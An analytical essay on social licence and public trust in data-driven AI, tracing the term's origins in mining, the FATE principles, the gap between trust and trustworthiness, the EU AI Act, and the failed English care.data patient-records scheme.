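# Social licence and public trust in data-driven AI: how fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics bear on acceptance

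## What a social licence is and how the term reached data and AI

A social licence is the informal permission that people give or refuse an organisation for an activity the law already allows. The term comes from business, and much of the writing on it concerns mines, mills and pipelines. Since the mid-2010s, medical researchers have applied it to the reuse of patient records. The same reasoning extends to artificial intelligence, because AI systems learn from records of people and are then used to sort, score or advise people.

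A social licence is the continuing tolerance of the people an activity affects. A legal licence is a document that a ministry or regulator grants to a named holder, with written conditions and usually an expiry date. The holder keeps it until it expires or the authority revokes it by a set procedure. A social licence is unwritten and has no fixed term, and people can withdraw it overnight, without giving reasons, by protesting, boycotting, suing or refusing to cooperate. Joyce and Thomson (2000), in *Earning a Social Licence to Operate*, advised mining companies in Latin America that such a licence can come only from their neighbours, not from any civil authority, political structure or legal system.

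They also explained why a permit so often failed to settle the matter. In Latin America the state usually owns the minerals underground while somebody else owns the land on top, so a foreign firm could hold a valid right to dig and owe the people living there only the market price of their fields. Many of those people did not believe that their government would enforce its environmental laws or send any of the wealth back to the district. Conflicts multiplied while governments were modernising their mining codes.

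### Where the phrase came from

Jim Cooney, then director of international and public affairs at the Canadian mining company Placer Dome, is usually credited with the term "social licence". According to *The social license to operate* (2019), a conference paper on the mining industry's use of the term, Cooney used it at a World Bank meeting in Washington in March 1997 to argue that companies needed more than a government's permission. *Reflections on the 20th anniversary of the term 'social licence'* (Cooney, 2017) also places the term's origin in the mining industry in the late 1990s. A rival account credits Henson Moore, who used the phrase in a paper-industry magazine in October 1996. Frank Vanclay, a Dutch-based scholar of social impact assessment, still credited Moore in August 2024 in *Social Licence to Operate*, a reading list for the International Association for Impact Assessment.

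Vanclay has since changed his mind. Moore told him in 2018 that he had not invented the phrase and could not recall where he had picked it up. So Vanclay (2026), in *Questioning the origin of the expression ‘social licence to operate’*, searched academic databases and newspaper archives, and found three uses earlier than either man's. Florence Hamrick, a doctoral student in education whose oral examination took place in November 1995, wrote that the public's understanding of what colleges are for gives colleges "something like a social license to operate". John Colligan, a Shell director, warned an oil-industry audience in June 1996 that a company could lose its social licence. Don Argus, the head of National Australia Bank, said in August 1996 that Australian banks had only a tenuous hold on their social licence. None of the three explained the phrase, which suggests that they expected their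 audiences to know it.

The phrase "licence to operate", without "social", is older still. From 1993 to 1995 the Royal Society of Arts in London ran an inquiry called Tomorrow's Company into what makes British firms succeed over the long run. Its final report uses "licence to operate" 14 times to refer to public confidence in a firm's conduct, not to a permit. Mark Goyder, who directed the inquiry, told Vanclay that he first heard the idea in 1992 from Bob Malpas, a former managing director of BP, who said it was current in the extractive industries. By 1993 a community team at the British chemical company ICI had protecting the company's "licence to operate" as one of its aims. The Yale academic Brad Gentry also recalls hearing the term from chemical companies or their trade associations, perhaps in connection with Responsible Care, the industry's voluntary safety and environmental programme.

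Vanclay uses dated documents to prove that neither Cooney nor Moore came first. He also suggests that publicity around the inquiry carried the idea into boardrooms around the world, but acknowledges that this is conjecture. He does not know who first put "social" in front of "licence". One early candidate is a columnist at the *Investors Chronicle*, who misquoted the inquiry in November 1996 and added the word. It seems clear that managers took up the phrase to describe a risk to their own companies, and many later definitions still view the public from the company's perspective.

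Sociologists had been using "licence" in a different sense for decades. In the 1950s the American Everett Hughes wrote of the licence that society grants to certain occupations to do what other people may not do. Surgeons, for example, may cut into strangers, and priests may hear confessions and keep them secret. A profession uses this licence to claim a mandate, meaning the right to define proper conduct in everything that touches its work. Hughes's licence exempts its holder from ordinary rules, whereas the executive's social licence adds obligations beyond the legal ones. Both senses apply in research on medical data, which causes some confusion. Researchers who want to read records without asking each patient are seeking an exemption from the rule of confidentiality, and the public that tolerates the exemption expects them to behave better than the law requires.

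### The main definitions

In an early field study, *Social License and Environment Protection*, Gunningham, Kagan and Thornton (2002) examined why some firms cut pollution further than the law demands. They chose the pulp and paper industry as a hard test because competition is fierce, profits fluctuate, and buyers rarely pay extra for greener paper. They studied 14 mills in the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand through about 70 interviews with managers, regulators and activists. On average, the mills discharged 37 percent of the water pollution that their permits allowed. One manager told them, "We have to continuously convince the public we have a right to exist."

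For these researchers, a social licence means that a company must meet society's expectations and avoid whatever society, or influential groups within it, will not accept. The abstract of the published article, *Social license and environmental protection*, adds that this holds "whether or not those expectations are embodied in law". Because influential groups count, a well-organised campaign can set the terms without majority support. Gunningham and colleagues set the social licence beside a legal one and an economic one, meaning the demands of shareholders, lenders and customers. The three interact. For example, campaigners can sue over a permit or push a regulator to tighten it. In *Government Approval Not Enough, Businesses Need Social License* (2014), John Morrison of the Institute for Human Rights and Business instead lists political, legal and social licences.

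The pulp study could not quantify the social pressure on each mill, so its evidence that this pressure caused the cleaner water is qualitative and rests largely on what managers said about their own motives.

In 2011, Ian Thomson and the consultant Robert Boutilier defined a social licence as the level of approval that a project, organisation or industry gets from its stakeholders, the people with an interest in it. This is the mining industry's best-known definition, and *Conceptualising social licence to operate* (Stuart, Bond and colleagues, 2023) adopted it because it is broad enough to cover most rival definitions. Thomson and Boutilier pictured the levels as a pyramid. At the bottom, people withhold or withdraw the licence. They accept a project, perhaps grudgingly, when they come to see it as legitimate, meaning that it respects the established formal and informal rules. They approve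 of it when they also find the company credible. They reach the top only with trust, and there they identify with the project and regard its future as partly their own.

It is uncertain whether approval climbs in that order. Boutilier and Thomson, in *Modelling and Measuring the Social License to Operate*, reported that their first survey of stakeholders at a Bolivian mine did not show the levels building on one another. A later 15-statement questionnaire at the same mine did fit a cumulative pattern, but they had to modify the model. Vanclay sees a social licence as a metaphor for a relationship that keeps changing, and thinks nobody should try to measure it. He also warns that although open protest proves a licence is missing, a lack of protest does not prove that anyone has granted one. This warning applies especially to data.

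The definition that bears most directly on data comes from medical ethics. Muller, Kalkman and colleagues (2021), in *The social licence for data-intensive health research*, searched three databases, found 220 publications that used the term, and kept the nine that described it in a health-research setting. They broke each definition down into who grants the licence, who receives it, for what activity, and on what condition. All nine name the recipient, whether a profession, a company or a public body, but only three specify who grants the licence. None describes the activity in much more detail than phrases like "to do things", and four give a reason why anyone would grant the licence.

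Muller and colleagues then defined a social licence for health research as society's intangible permission for public or private researchers to collect, use and share health data. They say researchers have this permission because their activities are trustworthy, which they explain as "trusted to be in line with" the values and expectations of the patients concerned, other stakeholders and the public. This definition is far more specific than the pyramid, but it treats being trusted as the same as deserving trust. On a literal reading, a skilful deceiver who is trusted without deserving it would hold a valid licence.

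### Three neighbouring ideas

A social licence differs from corporate social responsibility, though people often use the terms as synonyms. Corporate social responsibility covers the commitments that a company takes on voluntarily towards its workers, its surroundings and society. The two ideas developed together, but a company chooses those commitments and can audit them itself, whereas Joyce and Thomson explicitly ruled out obtaining a social licence through an internal audit. A company may still face a blockade even if its sustainability report shows no failings.

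In political philosophy, the social contract explains a state's authority by an implicit agreement with the people it governs. Some writers on Big Data have argued that mass data collection is changing the terms of that agreement. Muller and colleagues think the social licence fits health research better, because such research involves both public bodies and private firms, while the social contract concerns governments and the people they govern. The licence is also narrower, since people can refuse it to one hospital scheme or company without questioning the state's authority.

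Formal community consent is the concept closest to a social licence. Free, prior and informed consent is a right, held above all by Indigenous peoples, to make an informed decision about a project on their land before it starts. Stuart and colleagues note that some authors define the social licence as this right. Most keep the two apart, because consent requires an identifiable community, a procedure, and a point at which the community can refuse. Carnegie Council's *Corporate Social License and Community Consent* describes firms that resist formal consent because they fear losing sites and giving a small group a veto. The commentary calls this fear unfounded and cites a World Resources Institute estimate that Shell may have avoided as much as $72 million in delay costs by seeking consent in the Philippines. Still, a firm that fears a veto will be much more comfortable with a social licence,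 which involves no vote and no defined electorate. Critics of the concept have attacked this vagueness.

### From mines to medical records to AI

The phrase spread beyond mining. Politicians and environmentalists took it up in the Canadian dispute over oil pipelines, as CFJC Today's *How social licence came to dominate the pipeline debate in Canada* recounts, although Cooney had been thinking of mines in developing countries. A Northern Ireland Assembly document quotes definitions from the United Kingdom's Civil Aviation Authority and the International Atomic Energy Agency, and both use the phrase "ongoing approval".

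In 2015 the medical sociologist Pam Carter and colleagues brought the idea to data, using it to explain why care.data, a lawful scheme to pool English patients' records, met such resistance. According to Muller and colleagues, Carter's group drew on both Hughes and the corporate usage, and named three conditions for a licence: reciprocity, non-exploitation and service to the public good. Muller and colleagues argue that the comparison with mining and logging is apt because the public has a stake in what happens to the records, and the benefits and risks of sharing them can fall on different people. For example, a patient bears the risk of a leak, while the benefit may go to future patients or to a company's shareholders.

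The step from there to AI is short, because data-driven AI is software that gets its behaviour from examples instead of from rules written by a programmer. The computer scientist Jeannette Wing describes the basic case in a post for Columbia University. Engineers feed data to a learning algorithm, which produces a model that can classify new data or make predictions. A model trained on a bank's past loan decisions will learn to judge the next applicant. Wing points out that if the bankers were prejudiced, the records will reflect it, and so will the model. The large language models behind today's chatbots also start by learning from examples. Their examples are vast quantities of text, most of it written by people who never had that use in mind.

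Such a system needs people's records to learn from, and it needs their tolerance when a deployer, the firm or public agency that puts it into use, applies the results to them. People can withhold either. Patients who fear that their records will be passed on may tell their doctors less. Users can leave a service, applicants can demand a human decision, and voters can press for a ban. Joyce and Thomson observed that a mining company cannot choose where the ore lies, so it has to come to terms with the people who live above it. A health service that wants to predict illness among its own patients is in much the same position, because the records it needs can come only from them.

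The comparison fails in one respect, because villagers can see a mine, whereas the people whose records train a model live in many places, have no shared place to meet, and often do not know that the model exists. Wing remarks that others now hold more information about us than we hold ourselves. It is therefore hard to say who would grant a social licence for an AI system, and a deployer can easily assume that people have given permission when they do not know about the system.

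### Where the four principles come from

Fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics, often shortened to FATE, are the standard list of what an AI system needs to deserve public confidence. The list is more recent than the social licence and has a separate history. Its first three items were the title of a one-day workshop held on 12 December 2014 in Montreal, at the machine-learning conference now called NeurIPS. The programme entry, *Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning*, lists Moritz Hardt and Solon Barocas as the organisers.

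A 90-day review of Big Data, which President Obama ordered early in 2014, prompted the workshop. The reviewers concluded that the technology could do harm beyond invading privacy. They worried in particular that automated decisions could discriminate unintentionally and that outsiders could not see how the algorithms worked. According to the abstract on NeurIPS's *Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning* page, the organisers wanted to answer the review's call for more technical expertise against discrimination in fields such as employment, healthcare and policing. In mathbabe's *Fairness, accountability, and transparency in big data models* (2014), a blog report by a participant, the writer recalls that these questions had been on nobody's agenda in 2011, as far as the writer knew.

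The organisers asked the participants technical questions about the properties of systems, and did not ask whether the public would accept them. They asked how a classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories, can stay accurate without discriminating, and which mathematical definitions of fairness make sense. They also asked whether a model can be powerful and still easy to interpret, whether it remains accurate once the people it assesses know which signals it relies on, and how an outsider can test whether an existing system complies with a policy.

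The workshop became an annual event and led to a conference, whose first papers appear in PMLR's *Proceedings of the 1st Conference on Fairness, Accountability and Transparency*. Wing credits a Microsoft Research group in New York with adding the "E" for ethics. She added an "S" for safety and security, and acknowledged that the list might be incomplete and that its items overlap. For instance, transparency can help make a system safer, and accountability can make it fairer.

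So specialists in machine learning drew up the list to improve their systems, without asking affected people what would win their permission. The link to public acceptance was a further claim, and Wing's post is a typical example of it. She wrote that by attending to these properties early, "we will build systems that people can trust". She offered no evidence that people who meet a fair, transparent or accountable system trust it more, or that trusting it leads them to accept it.

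## Trust, trustworthiness, acceptance and the argument that joins them

Wing's promise of systems "that people can trust" could mean that people will trust them or that people would be right to. Claims that good conduct wins a social licence often shift from one meaning to the other, and then to a third idea, that people will tolerate the system.

### Five terms that come apart

Trust is a willingness to be vulnerable to another party because one expects it to act well. Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2023), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act*, give a similar definition and add that the person who trusts is uncertain what the other party intends. Trust is also specific to a task. In her 2013 talk *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, the British philosopher Onora O'Neill said she would trust a certain schoolteacher to teach small children to read,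 but not to drive the school minibus.

Reliance requires less than trust. To rely on something is to act on the supposition that it will do what you need, and you may do so without much confidence if you have nothing better. *Honesty and Its Limits* (Nejati-Mehr, Friedl and Ward, 2026) repeats Annette Baier's example of Immanuel Kant's neighbours, who used his regular habits as a clock. If Kant had slept in one day, they would have been late and annoyed, but he would not have betrayed them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* gives Katherine Hawley's example of one person who counts on another for lunch. This is only reliance until the two make a habit of eating together and discuss the next day's meal. Then there is a commitment, and the one left without lunch can reasonably expect an apology.

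Trustworthiness is the competence, honesty and good will that would make trust deserved. O'Neill lists competence, honesty and reliability instead, and illustrates the need for reliability with competent and honest friends whom she would not trust to post a letter, because they forget. Trustworthiness belongs to the party being trusted and trust comes from others, so either can exist without the other.

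Acceptance is whether people tolerate, support or use something, and acceptability is whether it deserves that response. Surveys can measure acceptance but can't settle whether something is acceptable. For example, Laux and colleagues describe an experiment by Kennedy and others on programs that predict whether an offender will commit another crime. Respondents thought it worse for the program to miss someone who would reoffend than to flag someone who would not. Many systems of criminal law rank the two errors the other way round, so a program designed around the respondents' preference might be popular and still unjust.

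People sometimes reject reliable systems. Psychologists use the term "algorithm aversion" for the tendency to trust an algorithm less than a human adviser even after seeing that the algorithm is more accurate. The tendency is not universal, since Kennedy's respondents gave an algorithm's advice more weight than an expert's. It is also not necessarily foolish. A defendant may want a human judge, even a slower and more error-prone one, because a human can listen.

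In the reverse case, people trust, rely on and accept a system that is neither trustworthy nor acceptable. An example would be a health chatbot that responds kindly at any hour but misses the early signs of sepsis. It could still get excellent ratings, because most of its users are well and the few it harms may never trace the harm to it.

Other people use AI they distrust. *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), which drew on interviews with students and recordings of them thinking aloud, found that they doubted AI's reasoning and mathematics but still used it heavily. They valued being able to use it around the clock and make mistakes without being judged. One said, "If I am stuck at 2 AM, AI is my only option." From usage figures alone, this student would look like a satisfied customer. Public services are a harder case because citizens often have to use them, and pay for them through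 taxes, whether or not they want an AI system involved.

Finally, people can trust an organisation and still refuse what it proposes because they object to the purpose. A patient may have complete faith in her hospital's competence and honesty but not want it to share her scans with a drug company, because she thinks nobody should make money from illness.

### The argument in four premises

Written out in full, the usual case for good conduct has four premises:

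1. Deployers need cooperation or tolerance that law alone cannot secure.
2. People give it when they trust the deployer.
3. Trust rises when people perceive fairness, accountability, transparency and ethical conduct.
4. What people perceive tracks real conduct well enough.

The conclusion is that good conduct earns acceptance.

MIT Sloan Management Review's *AI-at-Scale Hinges on Gaining a 'Social License'* gives managers a version of this argument. It advises companies to earn a social licence by being open, being able to justify their algorithms and talking to everyone affected. It warns that responsible conduct may foster trust but cannot replace it. It takes premise 4 for granted, because it does not discuss how the public would tell a responsible company from one that merely looks responsible.

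Premise 1 would be false if deployers could generally carry on unhindered despite public dislike. The magazine's main example suggests that they cannot. Clearview AI, an American company, collected more than 3 billion images from the internet and sold software that matched faces against them. After The New York Times reported on it in January 2020, many people called for a ban, and Twitter, YouTube and Facebook demanded that it stop. When the company offered its software for tracing COVID-19 contacts that spring, the outcry discouraged its use. But Clearview had already been selling to police forces, universities and businesses while few of the people in its database had heard of it. Tolerance matters only to a deployer whose work people can notice and obstruct. A court or a tax office can withstand public dislike better than a start-up, although Laux and colleagues point out that a public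 body can also lose support and compliance when trust falls.

Premise 2 would be false if trust could rise or fall without any change in cooperation. The student at 2 AM and the patient with her scans are exceptions, but a general rule can survive some exceptions. A survey of Americans by Zhang and Dafoe is a more serious problem for the premise because, as Laux and colleagues report, people's trust in the organisations that develop and manage AI did not predict whether they supported developing it. Causation may also run from acceptance to trust. Research on food technologies suggests that people who already like or dislike a technology may express that attitude both in how risky they call it and in how much they trust those in charge of it. If so, a deployer that raised trust would be changing an effect of people's attitude rather than the attitude itself.

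Evidence that people noticed good conduct but trusted the deployer no more, or trusted it less, would damage premise 3. Something like this seems to have happened when the United Kingdom began to require annual reports to Parliament on the use of animals in laboratories. The reports were supposed to build confidence through openness, but apparently only increased mistrust of scientists and drug companies. This one case cannot show what people would have thought without the reports, but it does show that premise 3 is an empirical claim and can fail.

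Premise 4 would be false if deployers could change their conduct without changing what people perceive, or change what people perceive without changing their conduct. The argument for good conduct depends on this premise more than on any other, because the first three alone support only the conclusion that a deployer needs to look fair, which is usually easier than being fair.

Even if all four premises are roughly true, the conclusion may be weak. Suppose, for illustration, that the correlations between conduct and what people perceive, between perception and trust, and between trust and acceptance are each 0.5, a respectable figure in social science. If conduct affects acceptance by no other route, the correlation between them is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125. Conduct then explains less than 2 percent of the variation, so a deployer could behave much better and see hardly any difference in acceptance.

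### Does perception track conduct?

O'Neill has long argued that we should not expect it to do so unaided. In 2013 she called the common goal of more trust in society "a stupid aim". Bernard Madoff's clients trusted him, and he took their savings. She argued that people need to trust the trustworthy but not others.

In her 2009 lecture *What makes a Good Auditor?*, O'Neill explained why it is difficult to judge who is trustworthy. Untrustworthy people have to hide what they are, because a false promise fails if everyone can see through it. Evidence of trustworthiness is therefore scarce where it matters. Opinion polls do not supply it, because they record attitudes to whole types of people. In 2007, for example, 90 percent of British respondents generally trusted doctors to tell the truth and 18 percent trusted journalists, but a person choosing a doctor needs to know about that doctor. Popularity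 is no better a guide. O'Neill replied to the advertiser's claim that 50,000 buyers of a biscuit cannot be wrong by saying that "they jolly well can". Mistrust can also be misplaced, as when parents who mistrusted the MMR vaccine refused it and exposed their own and other people's children to measles.

O'Neill's positive proposal starts from the fact that trust is for the other party to give. A deployer cannot manufacture or rebuild it, but can be trustworthy and supply evidence of this that people without expertise can use. Many official attempts to supply such evidence fail. Patients sign consent forms that they cannot follow, and school league tables add up exam grades as if every subject were equally hard. O'Neill's example of success is the shop where she buys socks, which accepts returns without asking questions. The shop has made itself vulnerable to her, and a dishonest shop would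 find that expensive to imitate. A deployer of AI could do something similar by letting people leave without penalty, or by reversing a contested decision before arguing about it.

O'Neill's historical evidence is weaker than her reasoning. In 2009 she found it startling that polls generally showed trust falling over the same decades in which accountability had grown. In 2013 she said that polls over time gave little sign of a decline, since the public still mistrusted journalists and politicians and still trusted judges and nurses. If she was right in 2013, the decline she described in 2009 cannot show that accountability backfired, though her point about usable evidence does not depend on that decline.

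Experiments support the worry that people's perceptions of an AI system can differ from how its developers and operators behave. Laux and colleagues describe an online experiment in which Naomi Aoki asked people in Japan about nursing care plans drawn up with an AI's help. More of them preferred such a plan to one made without AI when Aoki assured them that a human remained involved in the decision. Respondents could not see what the human did, so the assurance alone made the difference. Laux and colleagues infer that a developer could gain trust, at least for a while, by installing a supervisor who never changes anything. They also cite research by Bigman and others in which people felt less moral outrage at discrimination by an algorithm than by a person, so people may react less strongly to bad conduct when a machine carries it out.

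Krüger and Wilson (2022), in *The problem with trust*, argue that policy writers no longer care about the difference between trust and trustworthiness. They read more than 100 publications on AI and society and found governments treating public trust as a raw material. A report by the Nordic Council of Ministers called it "a type of gold". Krüger and Wilson note that trust depends on perception, so an industry can cultivate it without behaving well, and they cite a study of hedge funds that did this through the way they presented themselves. They chose their publications selectively, and official documents cannot show how often anyone has deceived the public, but these documents do show an incentive to seek trust without asking whether it is deserved.

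People can also reasonably distrust an institution that behaves well. The philosopher Naomi Scheman describes "rational distrust of the apparently trustworthy". People whose community has suffered discrimination by well-credentialled institutions have reason to discount credentials that reassure others. They may therefore distrust an honest AI deployer because of how other institutions treated their community.

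So premise 4 is true in some settings and false in others. It is most plausible where people deal with a deployer repeatedly, feel the results themselves and can compare experiences, as O'Neill can with her sock shop. It is least plausible where a model scores people once, without their seeing it, on grounds they could not check. Much data-driven AI works this way, so the usual argument is weakest in the field to which Wing and others apply it. Outside inspectors can make the premise more plausible in such cases, if people have reason to trust them.

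### Acceptable risk in the European Union

The European Commission based the AI Act on a shortened version of this argument. The Commission's 2020 White Paper on AI named lack of trust as a main obstacle to wider use, and the Act it proposed in 2021 was meant both to control the technology's risks and to encourage people to adopt it. Laux and colleagues show how the draft gave "trustworthy" a meaning by banning practices whose risks it called unacceptable and requiring that any risk remaining in a high-risk system be acceptable. Developers of many high-risk systems could either assess the systems themselves or pay an outside body to do so. A system that passed could go on the market as trustworthy AI.

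Laux and colleagues object that this merges two judgements that different people make on different grounds. Experts, many of them employed by the company selling the product, decide whether a risk is acceptable. Citizens decide whether to trust, and they consider the public body using the system, its officials and its record as well as the software. The draft defined roles for providers, users and distributors, but not for the people the system makes decisions about. It also settled acceptability once, before sale, whereas people judge trustworthiness over time by seeing how an institution handles complaints and failures.

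Another of Aoki's Japanese experiments shows how the two judgements can differ. People trusted a government chatbot less with questions about parental support than with questions about sorting waste, although the draft Act classed neither use as high-risk. Existing research also did not show that the Act would raise trust. Laux and colleagues searched two databases, found 541 papers, and narrowed them to nine empirical studies of what makes citizens trust public institutions that use AI or similar technology. They acknowledge that their criteria were strict, but none of the nine studies had participants from the European Union.

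A regulator might reply that it has to draw a line somewhere, and that it can check a risk file before a product goes on sale but cannot check a relationship. Ho and Caals (2024), in *How the EU AI Act Seeks to Establish an Epistemic Environment*, offer a fuller defence, based on the version that the European Parliament approved. They read the Act's requirements as proxies, or measurable stand-ins, for trustworthiness, which nobody can observe directly. The Act also provides for testing in real conditions and for regulatory sandboxes, where developers try out new systems under supervision, so regulators can revise the proxies as they learn. This partly answers the complaint that the law judges trustworthiness only once. It does not affect premise 4, because a proxy helps citizens to trust well only if it follows real conduct and they know that it exists.

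### Can anyone trust a machine?

All of this assumes that people can trust AI, but many philosophers think we can only rely on it. If an alarm clock fails, its owner is frustrated, but it would be odd to feel betrayed, because the clock made no commitment and had no good will toward its owner. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who sat on the EU's expert group on AI, called trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense" on these grounds. He argued that only people can be trustworthy, and that robust AI will make an unethical company more effective at behaving unethically.

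Nejati-Mehr and colleagues argue that trusting someone is one way of treating them as a person, and that honesty makes sense only between parties who could trust each other. Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models treats the model in something like this way, so Anthropic can consistently ask it to be honest. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has proposed a "Scientist AI" whose safety depends on its having no agency. Nejati-Mehr and colleagues think Bengio should ask for reliability from that system, as one would from a calculator, rather than honesty. They take no position on whether an AI could ever be a person.

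The best reply comes from Simion and Kelp, who keep Hawley's link between trust and commitment but do not restrict it to persons. They define trustworthiness as a disposition to meet one's obligations. An artefact's function, which comes from its designers' intentions or from the history that explains why people keep making it, sets norms for the artefact. A heart monitor ought to detect an irregular heartbeat, and one that regularly does so is meeting its obligation. Nejati-Mehr and colleagues doubt that a tool can have obligations in the relevant sense. That seems right about blame, since nobody holds a faulty monitor itself morally responsible for its errors. Ho and Caals add that people already trust things that are not individual humans. A patient may find a hospital's procedures complete and up to date and still not trust the hospital, because she suspects that the staff do not care.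 The trust she withholds is trust in an institution, and it involves more than reliance. But a hospital is made up of people who can care, so the example supports trust in deployers better than trust in software.

The disagreement over whether machines can be trusted is partly about what "trust" means. One model that Ho and Caals discuss starts from "simple trust", which means relying on something without looking for further information about it. In that sense, anyone can trust a thermostat. The disagreement is also about who has wronged whom when a system does harm. If machines can only be reliable, the wrongdoer has to be a person or an organisation, and a social licence has to be a licence for the deployer.

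Kerasidou, Kerasidou and colleagues (2021), in *Before and beyond trust*, would go further and, for now, stop asking patients to trust medical AI. Trusting a technology company, they argue, means accepting that it may betray you, and the public has had little evidence that it will not. They would start with reliance backed by enforceable law, because a company that expects penalties will behave predictably whatever its motives, and an injured patient will know whom to hold responsible. Trust might grow later, if companies come to deserve it. This replaces premise 2 with the more modest claim that people will cooperate when they are protected.

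But somebody has to enforce the law, so patients who do not need to trust the company must still trust the regulator. In a lecture published by the University of Cambridge, the speaker observes that people need trust because every guarantee is incomplete, and that the question of who guards the guardians has no full answer.

In *Beyond Abstract Compliance* (January 2026), Amugongo, Asino and Bidwell argue that trust in AI is a moral relationship between people, with the system in the middle. They reject both the search for trustworthy machines and the move to replace trust with reliance. They criticise checklists, audits and fairness metrics for treating trust as a property that engineers can build in and certify. Their alternative draws on Ubuntu, an African philosophy in which people become persons through their relationships with others. Its four principles are that developers should work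 with communities over the long term, respect persons as members of those communities, show integrity even where no law demands it, and practise "design publicity", which means publishing the reasons for a design along with its technical details.

The proposed example is software that advises doctors on antibiotics. Patients, clinicians and pharmacists would help decide what the system is for, which data it may use and what counts as success, such as fewer needless prescriptions without slower treatment. A committee representing all three groups would keep reviewing the system after launch, and the developers would be able to return to an earlier version if an update made it worse. On this view, distrust from people with a history of being mistreated is legitimate, and a deployer should not try to correct it.

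The proposal is attractive partly because committee members would see the deployer's conduct at first hand, which would strengthen premise 4. But Amugongo and colleagues illustrate their principles with scenarios and do not report a trial, so it is unknown whether such committees produce trust, or well-placed trust. A long relationship can also be used to deceive. Nejati-Mehr and colleagues imagine a woman called Melanie who is helpful and truthful to her victim for as long as it takes to steal the victim's money. To the victim, the early months would look just like friendship. The millions of people whose records train a large model also have no shared place to meet, and most of them would be relying on the word of the few on the committee.

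## Lawful but not accepted: the English patient-records scheme

The usual argument for good conduct rests on the premise that a deployer needs cooperation the law cannot supply. The standard medical example is care.data, a scheme to copy patients' records from family doctors into a national database for England. Parliament had authorised it, but the National Health Service (NHS) suspended it within weeks of telling the public.

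### From the 2012 Act to the suspension

Family doctors (general practitioners, or GPs) often know their patients for decades and record what they hear. Earlier national collections had covered only hospitals, or only those practices that chose to take part. Under the Health and Social Care Act 2012, Parliament created the Health and Social Care Information Centre and gave it the power to obtain identifiable information from every practice. Practices were obliged by their NHS contract to send it unless a patient had opted out. The NHS Constitution, a statement of patients' rights and responsibilities, was changed to include a matching expectation that patients would share their records for planning and research. Patients could ask the NHS not to share their records, but it could refuse if it thought the public interest outweighed their request.

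The Information Centre planned to collect records of most routine consultations every month. NHS England, which ran the scheme, gave it six aims. Five concerned better care and a better-run service, and the sixth was to promote economic growth by making England "the default location for world-class health services research".

In January 2014 NHS England sent out a leaflet called *Better information means better care*. Royal Mail delivered it to households, not to named patients, so it could easily be mistaken for junk mail. It listed the benefits of sharing records but none of the risks, although the Information Centre had acknowledged a small risk that somebody could re-identify people with rare diseases. It had no opt-out form and did not make clear who would get the data or on what terms. Patients who wanted to opt out had to speak to their GPs, who received no extra money or time for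 those conversations.

Many people never saw the leaflet. According to *Media content analysis of general practitioners' reactions to care.data*, only 23 percent of 1,400 people in one survey remembered receiving it, and 45 percent did not understand the scheme. In a survey of 600 GPs, 80 percent felt they did not know enough about the scheme either. *The care.data consensus?*, an analysis of Twitter posts, describes a show of hands at a conference for data protection officers that March, in which about half indicated that they had not received the leaflet. The Information Commissioner, who enforces data protection law, had not received it either. Royal Mail also did not deliver it to any household that had opted out of unaddressed post, and those households probably included many of the people who cared most about privacy.

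In February 2014, after an outcry from patients and doctors, the NHS suspended the scheme for six months. It never went ahead, and NHS England abandoned it in 2016.

### What Carter, Laurie and Dixon-Woods concluded

Carter, Laurie and Dixon-Woods (2015), in *The social licence for research*, set out to explain why the scheme ran into trouble, without judging whether it was right. They began with a 2006 complaint by the Academy of Medical Sciences that regulators were more cautious about medical records than patients themselves. The Academy urged regulators to "be bold". In effect, it was claiming that researchers already had a generous social licence and that only the rules stood in their way. The planners of care.data assumed much the same.

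Carter and colleagues doubted that the evidence supported so broad a conclusion. Most of it came from people who had agreed to join a particular study, often about an illness that mattered to them. They may hope to benefit themselves, and they can enjoy helping others with the same disease. Patients whose records leave the surgery every month unless they object have not agreed to any particular use of their data.

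Research on those volunteers also suggested that people decide by relying on cues rather than studying the details. These cues include the institution's reputation, the standing of the person asking, and a general sense that the project does good and that somebody is protecting them from harm. Consent forms matter even to people who barely take in the contents, because receiving one is a sign that the researchers take permission seriously. Widespread ignorance of care.data might therefore have done little harm if the NHS had given the right signals.

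Carter and colleagues call these signals warrants of trust, and their first explanation for the failure was that the warrants were defective. The NHS offered an impersonal leaflet, a precarious way of opting out and few chances to influence the policy. The researchers saw the leaflet as evidence that the planners had not understood what people needed to have confidence in the scheme, and did not think its missing details had caused the failure directly.

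The scheme also conflicted with what patients expect of a GP. People confide in their doctor because the doctor has a duty to keep the information private. That duty was never absolute, and patients do not legally own their records, but their expectations do not depend on these legal details. Some patients felt that monthly extraction turned a confidential relationship into a source of data, and critics warned that people would tell their doctors less.

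Finally, it was doubtful whether the scheme served the public good. People who contribute to research expect it to improve other people's care. But the NHS had tied research to economic growth, and it was unclear what insurers and other companies could do with the data. Even data transferred "within the NHS" could go to a separate legal body or a private contractor. Carter and colleagues did not rule out a commercial purpose, so long as the public could be confident that someone would hold data users to account.

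This diagnosis is an interpretation of documents and earlier research. Carter and colleagues did not ask patients about care.data, and some of their evidence comes from the same studies of volunteers that they thought the planners had overgeneralised from. Online comments from the public provide independent support. *You hoped we would sleep walk into accepting the collection* quotes people who expected patients to withhold information, and one who wrote "now I cannot trust my doctor". Online commenters are not a representative sample of patients, but their objections closely match the second part of the diagnosis.

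### A missing licence or a bad leaflet?

A simpler explanation is that the NHS botched the publicity. *Facilitating the ethical use of health data for the benefit of society* cites an in-depth analysis that gave mismanaged communication as one of the main reasons for the failure. NHS England held no press conference and ran no national television campaign. An official oversight panel called the leaflet "not fit for purpose". On Twitter, people who disagreed about the rest of the scheme agreed that its publicity was poor.

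That agreement is weaker than it seems, because supporters of care.data could blame the leaflet to save the scheme, while opponents could cite it as proof that the NHS had hoped nobody would notice.

The social-licence explanation can easily become circular. If the only evidence that care.data lacked a licence is the outcry, the missing licence cannot explain the outcry. Carter and colleagues avoid this by naming conditions, such as reciprocity and service to the public good, that an observer could check before any protest. But they checked these conditions in hindsight, after the outcry.

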